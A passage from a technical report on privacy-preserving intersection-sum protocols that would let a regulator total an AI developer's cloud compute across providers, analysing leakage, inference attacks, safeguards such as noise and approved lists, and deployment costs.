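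However, the servers see the total of every group they check. Suppose the second company's number is 5127 and the third company's is 5128. The group of numbers starting with 512 has a total of 155, so the servers split it and learn that one company used 90 units and the other 65. Neither is above the threshold, but the servers now have both companies' numbers and totals. The providers could hide the companies' identities by replacing each number with a hash made with a key the servers don't have.

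Mastic keeps the data private even if one of the two servers departs from the protocol, as long as the servers don't collude. This is a stronger guarantee than the other designs here offer. Mastic may also be the easiest to adopt, because IETF's *Mastic* (2025) is a draft specification that developers could build on if it becomes an internet standard.

Sorting could avoid both the leak and the pairwise comparisons. The servers would sort the hidden entries by identifier to put each customer's entries next to each other, and then add and compare them. Mouris and colleagues note that existing protocols of this kind count how often an item appears but do not add up weights. They expect that doing so would make the protocols considerably slower. A regulator might accept the delay, since it would not need an immediate answer.

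## What the intersection size and the sum give away

The case for a private protocol depends on its output revealing little beyond the developer's total. Google's documentation for the open-source version describes three ways a party could learn more than it should. A party could depart from the protocol's steps, for example if the querier sent the provider a single account's ciphertext to decrypt. It could follow every step but enter a list designed to extract information. Even if both parties are honest, the count and the sum could reveal something about the lists.

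Stronger cryptography can stop parties from deviating from the protocol, but it cannot stop them from inferring information from the intersection size and the sum. They could draw the same conclusions if a trusted referee took both lists and announced only those two numbers. The security theorems do not cover such inferences. Falzon and Tang note that the field has no clear test for which outputs are safe to reveal.

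### What one honest run reveals

Suppose the querier enters only the developer's own identifiers. From a count of zero at provider C, the querier learns that the developer is not a customer there, at least under those identifiers. From any higher count, it learns that the developer is a customer. If the count equals the number of identifiers entered, the querier also learns that all of them are on the provider's list. If three of five match, as at provider A, the querier cannot tell which of the ten possible groups of three is the right one.

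If the intersection size is one, the sum is the exact usage of the matching account. This will normally happen if providers combine each customer's accounts under one tax number, and the sum is then the developer's total usage at that provider.

When several accounts match, the sum partly hides the individual figures. *On the generic structures of the protocols for quantum auction* (2026) includes a calculation of how much a sum reveals, and the result applies to ordinary protocols too. It measures information in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the number of possibilities. Suppose that N numbers make up the sum and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. The sum then reveals

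H(N) − H(N − 1)

bits about each number, where H(N) is the uncertainty, in bits, about a sum of N such numbers.

| Numbers in the sum | Bits revealed about each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.64 (everything) |
| 2 | 0.721 |
| 3 | 0.316 |
| 10 | 0.076 |
| 50 | 0.015 |

For long lists the result is close to 0.72 ÷ N, so a sum over 5,000 shoppers reveals about 0.00014 bits about each. A developer's compute belongs with the shortest lists in the table, where the sum reveals much more about each value. If three providers hide their subtotals, a total of 102 reveals 0.316 bits about each subtotal. But the querier can still see that provider C has no matches, which leaves two subtotals and raises the figure to 0.721 bits.

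These are averages for evenly spread numbers, but cloud usage is unlikely to be evenly spread. If one account is much larger than the others, the sum is close to that account's figure. A sum of zero reveals that every figure in it is zero.

Each party also learns the length of the other's list. The querier learns how many accounts the provider has, or how many customers if the provider combines accounts. Providers can add dummy entries, so the length then gives only an upper limit on that number. The provider learns how many identifiers the querier entered, and a list of five suggests an inquiry into one company or a small group.

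Whether any of this is a breach depends on what each party is entitled to know:

| What a run reveals | Who learns it | Purpose or breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the developer is a customer | Querier | Part of the purpose, unless the querier is entitled only to the overall total |
| How much the developer used at this provider | Querier | The same |
| Length of the provider's list | Querier | A breach, usually minor |
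| Number of identifiers in the query | Provider | A breach, usually minor |
| Number of matches | Provider, in the reverse version | A breach if the inquiry is secret |
| The sum | Provider, in the original version | A breach, because the sum can identify the developer |

A provider that sees a nonzero match count knows that someone is investigating one of its customers, and it could warn the few customers large enough to be of interest. The masked-sum version avoids this by hiding both the count and the sum from the provider.

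If the querier is honest, almost everything that leaks is about the developer. This leakage is tolerable when the querier is a regulator that is allowed to know where the developer rents its compute, but not when the querier should learn only whether the developer has crossed the threshold. The developer takes no part in the protocol, so it can't refuse a run that would reveal too much.

### Asking about other companies

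A querier with permission to ask about one developer could add another company's identifier to its list. If the count at provider A then rises from 3 to 4 and the sum from 44 to 114, the querier learns that the added company is a customer and used 70 units. The querier has followed every step of the protocol, and the provider sees only that the list is one identifier longer.

It could test 1,000 companies in the same way with 1,000 runs. Refusing short queries would not prevent this, because an honest query about one developer may contain only a single tax number. Limiting the number of runs looks more promising, so researchers have studied how few runs an attacker needs for this kind of attack, which they call set membership inference.

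*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Guo, Han and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to study such attacks on protocols that reveal the intersection size. Its baseline attack works like a binary search. The attacker runs the protocol on its whole list of candidates, then splits the list in two and runs it again on one half. Subtracting that half's count from the total gives the count for the other half without another run.

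Jiang, Du and Yan (2024), in *AnonPSI*, illustrate the search with a list of four. In terms of cloud compute, suppose that a querier wants to know which of the companies W, X, Y and Z are customers of provider A:

1. It enters all four and gets a count of 3.
2. It enters W and X and gets 1. Y and Z must account for the other two matches, so both are customers.
3. It enters W alone and gets 0. X must therefore be the match from the previous run.

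This takes three runs instead of four. The reduction is much larger when a long list contains few matches. With one match among 1,000 companies, the attacker needs the first run and at most ten halvings. When matches and non-matches are well mixed, most halves contain both, so the attacker has to keep splitting. Raguso and colleagues therefore say the number of runs grows in proportion to the number of candidates in the worst case.

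The attacker can do better if it can guess which candidates are likely to match. Guo and colleagues call this the feature-aware attack and tested it on contact tracing for COVID-19. In that system, phones exchange random tokens over Bluetooth when their owners are close together, and users can later check how many of the tokens they collected belong to infected patients. According to Tiwari, in *Birds of a Feather Leak Together*, the simulated attacker collects tokens with its own phones, notes which people have symptoms, and groups the tokens by symptoms such as fever and cough. This puts many infected patients in the same groups. Guo and colleagues report that the attack found an average of 25.9 infected patients' tokens in 135 runs, 1.5 times the baseline.

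A querier could group AI companies in a similar way, for example by whether a cloud provider has invested in them. The grouping helps only if it predicts which companies are customers. Guo and colleagues found that the feature-aware attack beats the baseline when the link between features and membership is not weak.

The attacks were less effective in the advertising setting. Tiwari reports that, in the experiments on Google's protocol, the baseline attack found between 2.0 and 7.5 members in 15 to 60 runs, from lists of 512 to 2,048 candidates. That is a small share of each list, but a cloud provider might object to revealing even two customers' names.

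### Planning the splits

Jiang and colleagues argue that an attacker with few runs left should not split its list evenly. In their example, the attacker has a list of eight people, three of whom match, and may run the protocol twice. The first run uses all eight and returns a count of 3.

If the second run is on four people chosen at random, the attacker usually learns nothing definite about anyone. It learns something only if the four include no matches or all three matches. There are 70 ways to choose four people from eight, and five of them contain no matches. Another five contain all three, which shows that none of the four people left out match. Either result identifies four people as non-matches, so the average number identified is

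4 × (5 + 5) ÷ 70 = 0.57.

If the second run is on two people, there are 28 ways to choose them. In ten, neither matches, and in three, both do. The attacker then knows the status of both people, so the average is

2 × (10 + 3) ÷ 28 = 0.93.

A second run on just one person would do slightly better still, because it always identifies exactly one. Two runs, each on one person, would identify two people. The example shows that an even split can be a poor choice, but it doesn't show that choosing two people is best. Planning becomes useful when the protocol blocks very small queries or counts, or when the attacker has more runs.

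For longer attacks, Jiang and colleagues calculate in advance the best way to split a group, given its size, the number of matches in it and the number of runs left. For each possible split, their program calculates how likely each match count is, how many people the attacker could then expect to identify, and which half the attacker should search next. It solves the smallest groups first and uses those results for larger ones. The attacker can then look up the best split in a table during the attack.

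The method was tested on records of 255,668 people in Israel who took COVID-19 tests in spring 2020. The attacker could run the protocol ten times a day, and the data changed from one day to the next. The planned splits identified considerably more people than splits into equal halves did.

Another attack is faster but less certain. It assigns each person a probability of being on the other list, updates it after every run, and classifies the person once the probability crosses an upper or lower limit. With limits of 10% and 90%, around 8% of its classifications were wrong when it was allowed 20 runs, and around 6% when it was allowed 50. That might be accurate enough for a querier that wants to know which AI companies a cloud provider serves.

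### Choosing weights as well as names

In the inner-product version of the protocol, the querier also chooses a weight for each identifier. Falzon and Tang show how much an attacker can learn by choosing these weights carefully. Suppose that the querier gives the developer a weight of 1, the second company 1,000 and the third company 1,000,000. At provider A their usage is 44, 70 and 0, so the output is

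44 × 1 + 70 × 1,000 + 0 × 1,000,000 = 70,044.

The last three digits of the sum are the developer's usage, and the digits before them are the second company's. The third company adds nothing to the sum, so it either is not a customer or had no usage. One run has therefore revealed the usage of all three. The dishonest querier described earlier could get a similar result by tampering with ciphertexts, but here the querier only has to choose its weights.

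This is a serious drawback of the inner-product version, which otherwise suits cloud compute because it hides the count. The attack's main limit is the size of the numbers. If each usage figure can have four digits, testing 1,000 companies at once requires a number with about 4,000 digits.

Falzon and Tang's search-tree attack gets around this limit by giving every candidate in a group the same weight. In one of their examples, four candidates have a weight of 1, another four have 1,000, and the output is 150,000. The first group's usage therefore adds up to 0 and the second's to 150. Since usage can't be negative, none of the first four used anything, so the attacker can discard them and split the second group. With 27 candidates, three matches and three groups per run, the search takes three runs if the matches are close together on the list and seven if they are spread out.

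Their other three attacks treat each run as an equation. The unknowns are the candidates' usage figures, with zero for anyone who is not a customer, and the output of a run is a weighted sum of them. With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 independent equations are enough to calculate every figure. With fewer, there are infinitely many solutions, so the attacker needs other information to choose between them.

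- The maximum-likelihood attack uses knowledge of how the figures are distributed, for example that most are close to an average. It picks the most likely solution, which is only approximate.
- The compressed-sensing attack assumes that most candidates are not customers, so most of the unknowns are zero. It looks for the solution with the smallest total of absolute values, which under certain conditions is the true one.
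- The Fourier attack also relies on most unknowns being zero, but needs to know exactly how many are not. It uses weights from a Fourier transform, a method for breaking a signal into waves, to locate the customers and then calculates their figures.

All four attacks assume that the provider's list stays the same throughout and that the attacker knows the smallest and largest possible figures. In the table below, n is the number of candidates and k is the number who match. The search tree splits its candidates into ℓ groups in each run.

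| Attack | Number of runs | Result | Works if the querier chooses only identifiers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search tree | Grows with k × log n ÷ log ℓ | Exact | Only as a simple search like Guo's |
| Maximum likelihood | Slightly fewer than n | Approximate | Yes |
| Compressed sensing | About 2k × log₂(n ÷ k) | Exact | Yes |
| Fourier transform | 2k | Exact if k is small | No |

The search tree was the fastest in tests and handled the longest lists. The simulated victim had 100,000 records and the attacker had between 1,000 and 1,000,000 candidates. The search tree's calculations took between a few milliseconds and 90 seconds, not counting the protocol runs. The maximum-likelihood attack was much weaker. With 1,000 candidates, all of them matches, and figures from −1,000 to 1,000, its estimates were still off by an average of 78 after 950 runs.

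### Ten customers among a thousand companies

Compressed sensing is the most worrying attack on a standard intersection-sum, where the querier chooses identifiers but not weights. The querier can do this simply by including each candidate in some runs and leaving it out of others, which has the same effect as giving it a weight of 1 or 0.

A small example shows why this can work. Suppose that a run on eight companies gives a count of 1 and a sum of 70. The querier numbers the companies from 1 to 8 and plans three more runs:

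| Companies entered | Sum |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 5, 6 | 70 |
| 1, 3, 5, 7 | 70 |

Only company 5 is missing from the first group and present in the other two, so it is the customer and used 70 units. The querier could have chosen all three groups before seeing any results, which makes this attack harder to recognize than a halving search, where each query depends on the last answer.

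With more matches, the attacker uses random groups and a computer to solve the equations. If a provider has 10 customers among 1,000 candidates, Falzon and Tang's formula gives

2 × 10 × log₂(1,000 ÷ 10) = 20 × 6.64 ≈ 133 runs,

compared with 1,000 runs to test the companies one by one. In their experiments with these numbers, the attack recovered every figure exactly, and the calculation took less than half a second. The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the experiments suggest, since the theory calls for about 680 runs.

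The saving shrinks quickly as the number of customers rises. With 100 customers among the 1,000 companies, the formula gives 664 runs, and with 200 it gives 929. With 300 it passes 1,000, so the attacker might as well test each company individually. A large cloud provider could easily have several hundred customers on a list of 1,000 AI companies, so this attack is more dangerous when the provider is small or when most companies on the querier's list rent elsewhere.

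Query length might also reveal the attack. Each company appeared in 66 of the 133 runs, so an average query contained about 500 identifiers, while an honest query about one developer has only a handful. A more careful attacker could test five companies at a time. With only 10 customers among 1,000 companies, most groups would return a count of zero, and the attacker could rule out all five companies at once. It would need 200 runs to go through the list and up to about 30 more to identify the customers, which is fewer than 100 runs more than the attack with long queries.

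In the segmented variant, a querier can put each of the 1,000 companies in its own group and get a separate count and sum for every one in a single run. The provider can see that there are 1,000 groups of one, but it has to know that this is a reason to refuse. A limit on runs would not prevent this query unless groups also counted toward it.

### Who has to receive the sum

In the original version of the protocol, the querier gets only the intersection size. A malicious querier can use compressed sensing or a halving search to find out which companies are customers, but not how much compute they used. In the reverse and masked-sum versions, which are needed to total cloud compute, the querier also gets the sum, so it can recover their usage as well.

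A provider can also attack the querier by leaving accounts off its own list. Suppose the querier asks about the same developer in each run and provider A receives the count. Provider A can enter only half of its customers, check whether there is still a match, and keep halving the remaining candidates in later runs. With 100 customers large enough to matter and one match, it needs at most seven runs to find out whom the inquiry is about. However, the provider can't start a run itself, and whenever it leaves out the developer, the querier gets a total that is too low. A sum that suddenly drops to zero could make the querier suspicious.

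If the provider also receives the sum, it can use a faster attack by Jiang and colleagues, which works only for the party that holds the values. After a run, the provider searches its own records for every combination that has as many entries as the intersection and adds up to the sum. It then enters only one of these combinations in the next run. If the sum is unchanged, the provider has found the matches. If not, the new count and sum rule out many of the remaining combinations.

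The researchers tested this attack on advertising records from Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. One brand had 22,615 buyers, of whom 4,762 had clicked on its ads. The attack found more people per run than attacks that used only the count. Jiang and colleagues report identifying 3% of the users in a dataset within five runs.

When thousands of shoppers match, the attacker can examine only part of its list at a time. The attack would be much easier with cloud compute accounts, because a developer has so few that the provider could check every possible combination after a single run. The reverse version prevents this attack but not the slower one, while the masked-sum version prevents both.

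### Running the protocol every month

A regulator would probably want to repeat its query, since a developer can cross the threshold at any time. Repeated queries, even honest ones, reveal more than a single total does. Suppose provider A enters each account's usage since the start of the year, and the developer's sum is 44 at the end of September, 44 at the end of October and 59 at the end of November. The querier can tell that the developer used nothing at provider A in October and 15 units in November. Over a year, it would learn roughly when the developer started and finished its large training runs, which competitors would like to know.

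If the count rises from 3 to 4 in November, the developer has probably opened a new account. The querier cannot be sure how much of the 15 units belongs to that account unless it knows that the other accounts were idle. Hiding the providers' subtotals would help only partly, because if the overall total jumps in the same month as provider A's count, the querier can probably tell that the extra usage was at provider A.

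In the original version, the provider also learns more each month. In the earlier example, 100 large accounts form about 79 million possible groups. If the provider records usage so roughly that a sum can take only 1,000 values, all equally likely, about 79,000 groups will fit the first month's sum. Usage changes from month to month, so only about 79 of these groups should also fit the second month's sum, and probably only the right one will fit the third. Rounding might protect the developer's identity in a single run, but not for long if the provider keeps seeing the sum.

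Monthly runs make the deliberate attacks slower and less reliable. 133 runs would take 11 years. The equations from different months would also be inconsistent, because an account that used 70 units in June might use 20 in July. Attacks that use only the count are more robust, since a company's status as a customer changes less often than its usage, but a halving search can still go wrong if a customer leaves between runs.

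One of Guo and colleagues' simulations, involving a Facebook advertising tool that allowed one run a day, suggests that a slow schedule is not enough protection on its own. Tiwari reports that 30 runs identified between four and eight people, with no false positives. Tiwari says the experiments on Google's protocol were perfectly accurate because the victim's list only grew, so anyone the attacker found stayed on it. A provider's list of everyone who has rented compute since January would also only grow.

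Past months are a greater risk than future ones. Once June is over, its usage figures no longer change, so repeated runs on them exactly meet Falzon and Tang's assumption of a fixed list. They give annual statistics as an example of suitable data. A querier may have a good reason to rerun June, such as discovering a subsidiary it left out. But if it can rerun June as often as it likes, it can complete all 133 runs without waiting for new data. At 1,000 runs a day, for example, the attack would take a little over three hours.

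Falzon and Tang told Google about their attacks in November 2024, and the company updated its documentation. Google now warns that repeated runs on the same or related data could reveal more about the lists, and suggests requiring inputs that are large enough and different enough from one run to the next. The inputs to a monthly query about one developer are too small and too similar from month to month to meet these requirements.

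## Ways to limit what is revealed

Google suggests several safeguards in the documentation for its open-source version, including a minimum intersection size and random noise, but the library implements none of them. Anyone who builds the protocol for cloud compute has to choose safeguards and add them.

### A minimum number of matches

Ion and colleagues note that the parties can agree to withhold the sum unless the intersection reaches a minimum size. If providers combine each customer's accounts under one tax number, an honest query about a single developer would match at most one entry, so any minimum above one would block it.

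A dishonest querier could get around the rule. If the minimum is ten, the querier can enter ten companies that have publicly said they use provider A, then run the protocol again with the developer added. The second sum is higher than the first by the developer's usage, 44 units. In the masked-sum version, the provider might not be able to apply the rule at all, because it never sees the count.

A minimum number of matches suits the statistical question of how much compute two providers' shared customers use in total. That total is meant to cover many companies, so withholding it when only a few match loses little information.

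### Dummy entries

Dummy entries are made-up identifiers with a usage figure of zero. They change the length of a list, and sometimes the count, but not the sum. A querier could pad its list to 50 entries every time, even when it has only five identifiers, so that the provider could not tell from the length whether the inquiry was about one company or ten.

Blurring the count takes more care, because some of the dummies have to match. Case, Honaker and Movahedi (2021), in *The Privacy-preserving Padding Problem*, work out how to do this. If only the querier sees the count, their method has three steps:

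1. The parties agree on a public pool of, say, 28 dummy identifiers.
2. The provider secretly draws a random number from 0 to 28 and adds that many dummies from the pool to its list.
3. The querier adds all 28 to its own list.

If provider A draws 13 as the number of dummy matches to add, the querier gets a count of 16 instead of 3, while the sum is still 44. The protocol's shuffling prevents the querier from seeing which matches are dummies.

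The draw is most likely to be 14, and each step away from 14 is about 2.7 times less likely than the one before. The mechanism only adds matches, because removing real ones would change the sum. If the developer is not a customer of provider C and C draws 0, the querier gets a count of 0 and knows for certain that the developer is not a customer there. With a pool of 28, the chance of drawing 0 is below one in a million, compared with one in 29 if the provider picked a number from 0 to 28 with equal probability. Any count that is possible whether or not the developer is a customer is at most 2.7 times likelier in one case than in the other.

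Blurring the count is pointless if the querier also sees each provider's subtotal, because any subtotal above zero shows that the developer is a customer. Blurring is useful when the providers hide their subtotals with random numbers that cancel out in the total, because the dummy entries then largely keep the counts from showing which providers the developer uses. Each provider should first combine the developer's accounts into one entry, because three separate accounts would raise the factor of 2.7 to 2.7³, or about 20.

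The protection weakens with repetition. If the provider makes a new draw every month, the querier can average the counts, and after a year the factor could be as high as 160,000. The method also relies on the querier to enter the dummies. If it leaves them out, no dummies match and it sees the exact count. Case and colleagues therefore assume that both parties are semi-honest.

### Random noise on the sum

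The factor of 2.7 comes from a general standard called differential privacy. It requires that adding or removing any one entry on a list makes little difference to how likely each output is:

Pr[output with the entry] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output without it],

and the same with the two lists swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. At ε = 1 the factor is e, or about 2.7, and a smaller ε gives more privacy.

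A party can meet this standard for a sum by adding noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and a tail on each side. The noise has to be large enough to hide the biggest possible entry. If that entry is Δ, the scale of the noise is b = Δ ÷ ε and its standard deviation is √2 × b. For 5,000 shoppers who spent $200,000 in total, with purchases capped at $1,000 and ε = 1, the standard deviation is about $1,400, or 0.7% of the total, which an advertiser would hardly notice.

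Kacsmar, Khurram and colleagues, in *Differentially Private Two-Party Set Operations*, build a protocol that adds such noise to the count. One party encrypts its list. The other compares the encrypted list with its own without decrypting it, adds the noise and returns the encrypted result, so the first party never sees the exact count. The researchers say the same approach would work for a sum. In their example, only one person saw a very specific advertisement, so an exact sum would reveal that person's purchases. When the sum is one developer's total compute, that figure is what the regulator wants to know.

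Suppose that the largest account a provider might hold uses 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At ε = 1 the noise has a scale of 5 × 10²⁵ and a standard deviation of

1.41 × 5 × 10²⁵ ≈ 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

compared with a threshold of 10²⁶. The table shows how often the noisy total would be above the threshold, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP, if the parties added noise only once, to the overall total.

| Developer's actual total | Chance that the noisy total exceeds 100 |
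|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 50 | 18% |
| 102 | 52% |
| 200 | 93% |

For the developer in the running example, the answer is little better than chance. If each of the three providers added its own noise, the standard deviation would rise to about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is more than the threshold.

A larger ε would reduce both the noise and the privacy. Reducing the standard deviation to 5 units requires an ε of about 14, which makes e^ε more than a million. Even the larger noise from a smaller ε protects only one account at a time. To protect a developer with several accounts, Δ would have to cover all its usage at a provider, which is already 58 units at provider B.

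Falzon and Tang also doubt that differential privacy suits calculations that may cover only a single record. In their experiments, a little noise didn't stop inference attacks. With noise of standard deviation 5 on each sum, the 133-run compressed-sensing attack still recovered figures of up to 1,000 with an average error below 1. Falzon and Tang expect much larger noise to prevent exact recovery, but that much noise would also make a compute total too inaccurate to use.

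### Keeping the matches hidden

The parties can avoid revealing the count by never working it out in readable form. In circuit-based PSI, they run the comparison as a circuit, a fixed sequence of operations that is the same whatever the data, so the sequence itself gives nothing away. It works in three steps:

1. Both parties use the same hash functions to arrange their identifiers in tables, so that equal identifiers meet in the same position. They fill the gaps with dummies.
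2. A secure computation compares the entries in each position.
3. For each position, it produces the usage figure if there is a match and 0 if there is not. It splits every result into two random-looking shares and gives one to each party.

The table shows possible shares for the querier's five identifiers at provider A, if numbers wrap around to 0 after 999 and there are no extra dummy rows.

| Hidden usage | Querier's share | Provider's share |
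|---|---|---|
| 30 | 812 | 218 |
| 12 | 455 | 557 |
| 2 | 90 | 912 |
| 0 (no match) | 371 | 629 |
| 0 (no match) | 704 | 296 |
| Total: 44 | 432 | 612 |

Each party adds up its own column. The provider sends its total of 612 to the querier, which adds its own 432 to get 1,044. This wraps around at 1,000 to give 44. Rows without a match look the same as any other, so neither party learns how many rows matched. The provider also doesn't learn the sum.

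*Bifrost* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) joins tables for training machine-learning models, where hidden non-matching rows slow training and can ruin accuracy. Its protocol removes these rows, but both parties then learn how many matching rows remain, which is the intersection size. This is a bad trade for a compute total, because the querier has only a handful of rows and a row of zero doesn't change a sum. Circuit-based methods are less efficient than masking, but they hide the count without adding error.

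The parties can also keep the sum hidden and reveal only whether it exceeds a threshold, using a hidden comparison like the one in the ETH Zurich system. They would add their shares of the subtotals 44, 58 and 0, and the querier would learn only that the total is above 100, not the total itself, the subtotals or which providers the developer uses.

A yes-or-no answer may give a regulator too little information, since estimates of training compute can be wrong by 30%. The protocol could instead use two cutoffs and return "under", "over" or "unclear". If the threshold is 100 and the true figure is within 30% of the reported one, a reported total below 77 means the developer is under the threshold, and one above 143 means it is over. The regulator could follow up the unclear cases in another way.

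Even a yes-or-no answer about whether the total has passed a threshold reveals something. If the threshold is 100 units and the answer changes from no to yes in November, the querier learns that the total passed 100 that month. A querier that could change the threshold could find the total by halving the range with each query, and ten answers would identify one value out of 1,024. The software should therefore fix the threshold in advance. A querier could still get a similar result by adding companies to its list. If it knows that a second company used 90 units and enters both companies, it can infer from a yes that the developer used at least 10.

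### Approved lists, query limits and fixed dates

Someone has to check the list to stop a querier from adding other companies to it. Falzon and Tang discuss authorized PSI, in which a trusted third party approves identifiers beforehand and only approved ones can count as matches. Protocols of this kind can find the intersection or count its members, but extending them to functions like an intersection-sum is still an open problem.

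A cruder arrangement might be enough for cloud compute, where queries would be short and infrequent. The approver could be a judge or an independent office:

1. The querier shows the approver the developer's identifiers, the evidence that they belong to the developer, and the secret exponent for the run.
2. The approver repeats the masking and signs the masked list, together with the run's random string and the reporting period.
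3. The provider checks the signature before it replies.

The provider then knows that somebody has approved the query, but not whom it is about. This is an inference from how the masking works and has no published security proof. The approver would have to keep the exponent from the provider, which could otherwise use it to remove the masks and test guesses. The approver could also make sure that the querier had included any required dummies.

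A limit on the number of runs is easier to set up but weaker. A regulator that checks 20 developers every quarter needs 80 runs a year with each provider. A querier with the same allowance and no approved list could instead test 80 companies of its choice, one at a time. Falzon and Tang suggest that a proven minimum number of runs for any attack could guide such limits, but their results give only the number that particular attacks need, so nobody can yet say how many runs are safe.

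The approver is also the right party to count the queries about each developer, because it sees the developers' names. A provider can't tell whether two queries are about the same developer, since the masks change with every run. The approver could allow one run per developer for each reporting date.

Fixed dates also reduce what the totals reveal about a developer's training schedule. Quarterly totals reveal less than monthly ones, but a regulator might then learn up to three months late that a developer had crossed the threshold. Providers should save a copy of their records on each date, so that nobody has to rerun old periods with changed data. If the regulator later discovers a missing subsidiary, the approver could permit a run on that subsidiary alone. The regulator would learn the subsidiary's usage, but it could work that out anyway by repeating the full query and subtracting the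 old total.

### Making both parties follow the steps

An approved list is little use if the querier then departs from the protocol, for example by asking the provider to decrypt a single account's usage instead of the sum. *Two-Sided Malicious Security for Private Intersection-Sum with Cardinality*, by Miao, Patel and colleagues, presents a version in which this kind of cheating fails. Each party sends zero-knowledge proofs with its messages, which show that it followed the protocol but don't reveal its secrets. If a proof fails, the other party stops.

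The original masks are hard to combine with such proofs. A party would have to prove that it had hashed a real identifier before applying its exponent, instead of sending some other point on the curve. Miao and colleagues therefore use a different mask. The provider has a secret number k₁ and the querier has k₂, and the masked form of an identifier x is

g^(1 ÷ (k₁ + k₂ + x)),

where g is a public starting value. This is a pseudorandom function, meaning that its results look random to anyone without the key. It is "distributed" because each party holds part of the key. To mask one of the provider's identifiers:

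1. The querier encrypts k₂ and sends it to the provider.
2. The provider adds k₁ and x without decrypting. It multiplies the result by a random number a, adds a random multiple of q (the number of steps after which the powers of g repeat), and sends this back with g^a.
3. The querier decrypts the number, finds its inverse and raises g^a to that power. The random number a cancels out, leaving the masked identifier.

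In a small example that uses remainders after division by 23, let g be 2. Its powers repeat every 11 steps, so q is 11. If k₁ = 1, k₂ = 4 and x = 3, their sum is 8. The inverse of 8 is 7, because 8 × 7 = 56 leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 11. The masked identifier should therefore be 2⁷ = 128, which leaves a remainder of 13 after division by 23.

Suppose the provider picks a = 6 and adds 22. The querier decrypts 6 × 8 + 22 = 70 and also receives 2⁶ = 64, which leaves 18 after division by 23. The inverse of 70 is 3, because 3 × 70 = 210 leaves 1 after division by 11. The querier therefore computes 18³ = 5,832, which leaves 13 after division by 23. This is the correct masked value, and the querier gets it without seeing the 8 or the identifier.

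The querier then shuffles the masked identifiers and their encrypted usage figures, and proves that it shuffled both in the same way. The proof stops it from attaching one account's figure to every identifier, which the earlier reverse version allowed. The parties swap roles to mask the querier's list, so both parties end up with two lists they can compare.

The querier and the provider also split the key to the usage figures, and decrypting anything takes both halves. Each party computes the encrypted sum itself and applies its half of the key only to that result. If the querier asks about a single account instead, the provider won't apply its half to that ciphertext. Decryption produces g raised to the power of the sum, so the parties have to find the sum by trying values. This is easy for 44 units, and still manageable if the provider uses smaller units and the sum is in the hundreds of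 millions.

The protocol gives both parties the count and the sum, which is a drawback if the inquiry is secret. The querier could perhaps withhold its half of the final decryption, so that only the querier could read the sum. The provider would still see the count, and the published proof doesn't cover this change. A cheating party can also quit after getting its own output, before the other party gets one.

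Miao and colleagues measured the cost, using cloud prices at the time, with about a million items on each side. They tested one group of settings that reduces computing time and another that reduces data transfer.

| | Semi-honest protocol | Malicious security, less computing | Malicious security, less data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent | 66 MB | 437 MB | 276 MB |
| Processor time | 3 minutes | 10 hours | 79 hours |
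| Cost | 0.6 cents | 13 cents | 81 cents |

The cheaper version costs 13 cents, which is about 24 times as much as the semi-honest protocol but still trivial for a regulator. The tests used the curve P-256 and 1,536-bit keys, which now look too weak, so a new system would cost more.

None of these proofs shows that a party compiled its list honestly. The security definition compares the protocol with a trusted referee, and the referee accepts any list. Each party commits to its list at the start and can't change it during the run, but it can put anything on that list. If the querier adds the second company to its list, all its proofs are still valid, and it gets 114 instead of 44.

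The provider can cheat in the same way by entering 20 units for the developer instead of 44, perhaps to protect a valuable customer. The protocol could include a proof that each hidden figure lies in a permitted range, as Falzon and Tang suggest for other inputs. That would rule out negative usage, but it wouldn't catch the false 20, which is as plausible as 44. Only someone who can inspect the provider's bills could detect it. An auditor could check the bills and sign the usage figures, much as an approver signs the querier's list.

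### Which safeguards to choose

For a total about one developer, the safeguards rank as follows, from most to least useful:

1. **Approved lists, with fixed dates and a limit on runs.** These deal with the most serious risk, which is a querier asking about companies it has no right to investigate. They add almost no computing cost, but they need an approver that both sides trust.
2. **Hidden matches.** This is the only technical safeguard here that can keep the developer's own figures from the querier and still give a reliable answer. It is worth the cost if the law entitles the querier only to the overall total, or only to know whether the developer has passed the threshold.
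3. **Protection against malicious parties.** Providers would want this if they had to deal with a foreign regulator or a private body whose software they couldn't inspect. It matters less if contracts and code audits already keep the parties honest, which are among the factors that Ion and colleagues weighed before they settled for semi-honest security.
4. **Dummy entries.** They are cheap and hide the length of the lists well. They also hide which providers a developer uses, but only if the subtotals are hidden too and the querier doesn't repeat its query often.
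5. **Noise on the sum.** Enough noise to protect a large account makes the comparison with the threshold unreliable.
6. **A minimum number of matches.** It blocks honest queries about one developer, while a dishonest querier can get past it in two runs.

A regulator that is allowed to see each provider's subtotal could start with the masked-sum protocol, audited software and approved lists. If it is allowed to learn only whether the developer has crossed the threshold, it also needs hidden matches. It still needs approved lists because the circuit accepts any company the querier enters.

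## The cost with millions of accounts

The masked-sum protocol requires the provider to mask and encrypt every account on its list, even when a query is about one developer. The estimates below assume a list of 10 million entries, about three times the number of active LEIs worldwide. They grow in proportion to the list, so they would be about twice as large for a provider with 20 million entries.

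### What Google's runs cost

Ion and colleagues measured Google's deployment with 100,000 entries on each side. One run sent 8.1 MB and took 74 seconds on one core of a 3.5 GHz Intel Xeon desktop processor. That time covers both parties' calculations but not data transfer. At Google Cloud's prices, one run cost 0.084 cents and a typical day's 1,000 runs cost 84 cents. (One table in the paper lists 0.2068 hours for a run, but the cost and the daily total both match 0.02068 hours, or 74 seconds.)

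Speed mattered little because the results went into periodic reports. Each run had its own folder in shared storage, and each party checked the folders every few minutes for new files. The parties could therefore run the calculations on the cheapest kind of rented machine, which cost 1 cent per hour but which the cloud provider may take back at any time. Sending data to another company's data center cost 8 cents per gigabyte, so traffic made up three quarters of the price of each run, at 0.063 cents compared with 0.021 cents for the processor.

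Traffic within one region of Google's cloud cost only 1 cent per gigabyte. A querier could get a similar discount by renting a machine from the provider it is asking about, but the provider would then be running the computer that holds the querier's list.

The traffic would have been far greater without packing. In Google's settings a ciphertext takes up 768 bytes, however small the number inside it, and packing puts 65 usage figures into one ciphertext like groups of digits in a long number. Suppose two matching accounts of 30 and 12 units share a ciphertext as 030,012. To add them, the querier first has to line them up. It multiplies the ciphertext by 1,000 and adds the original:

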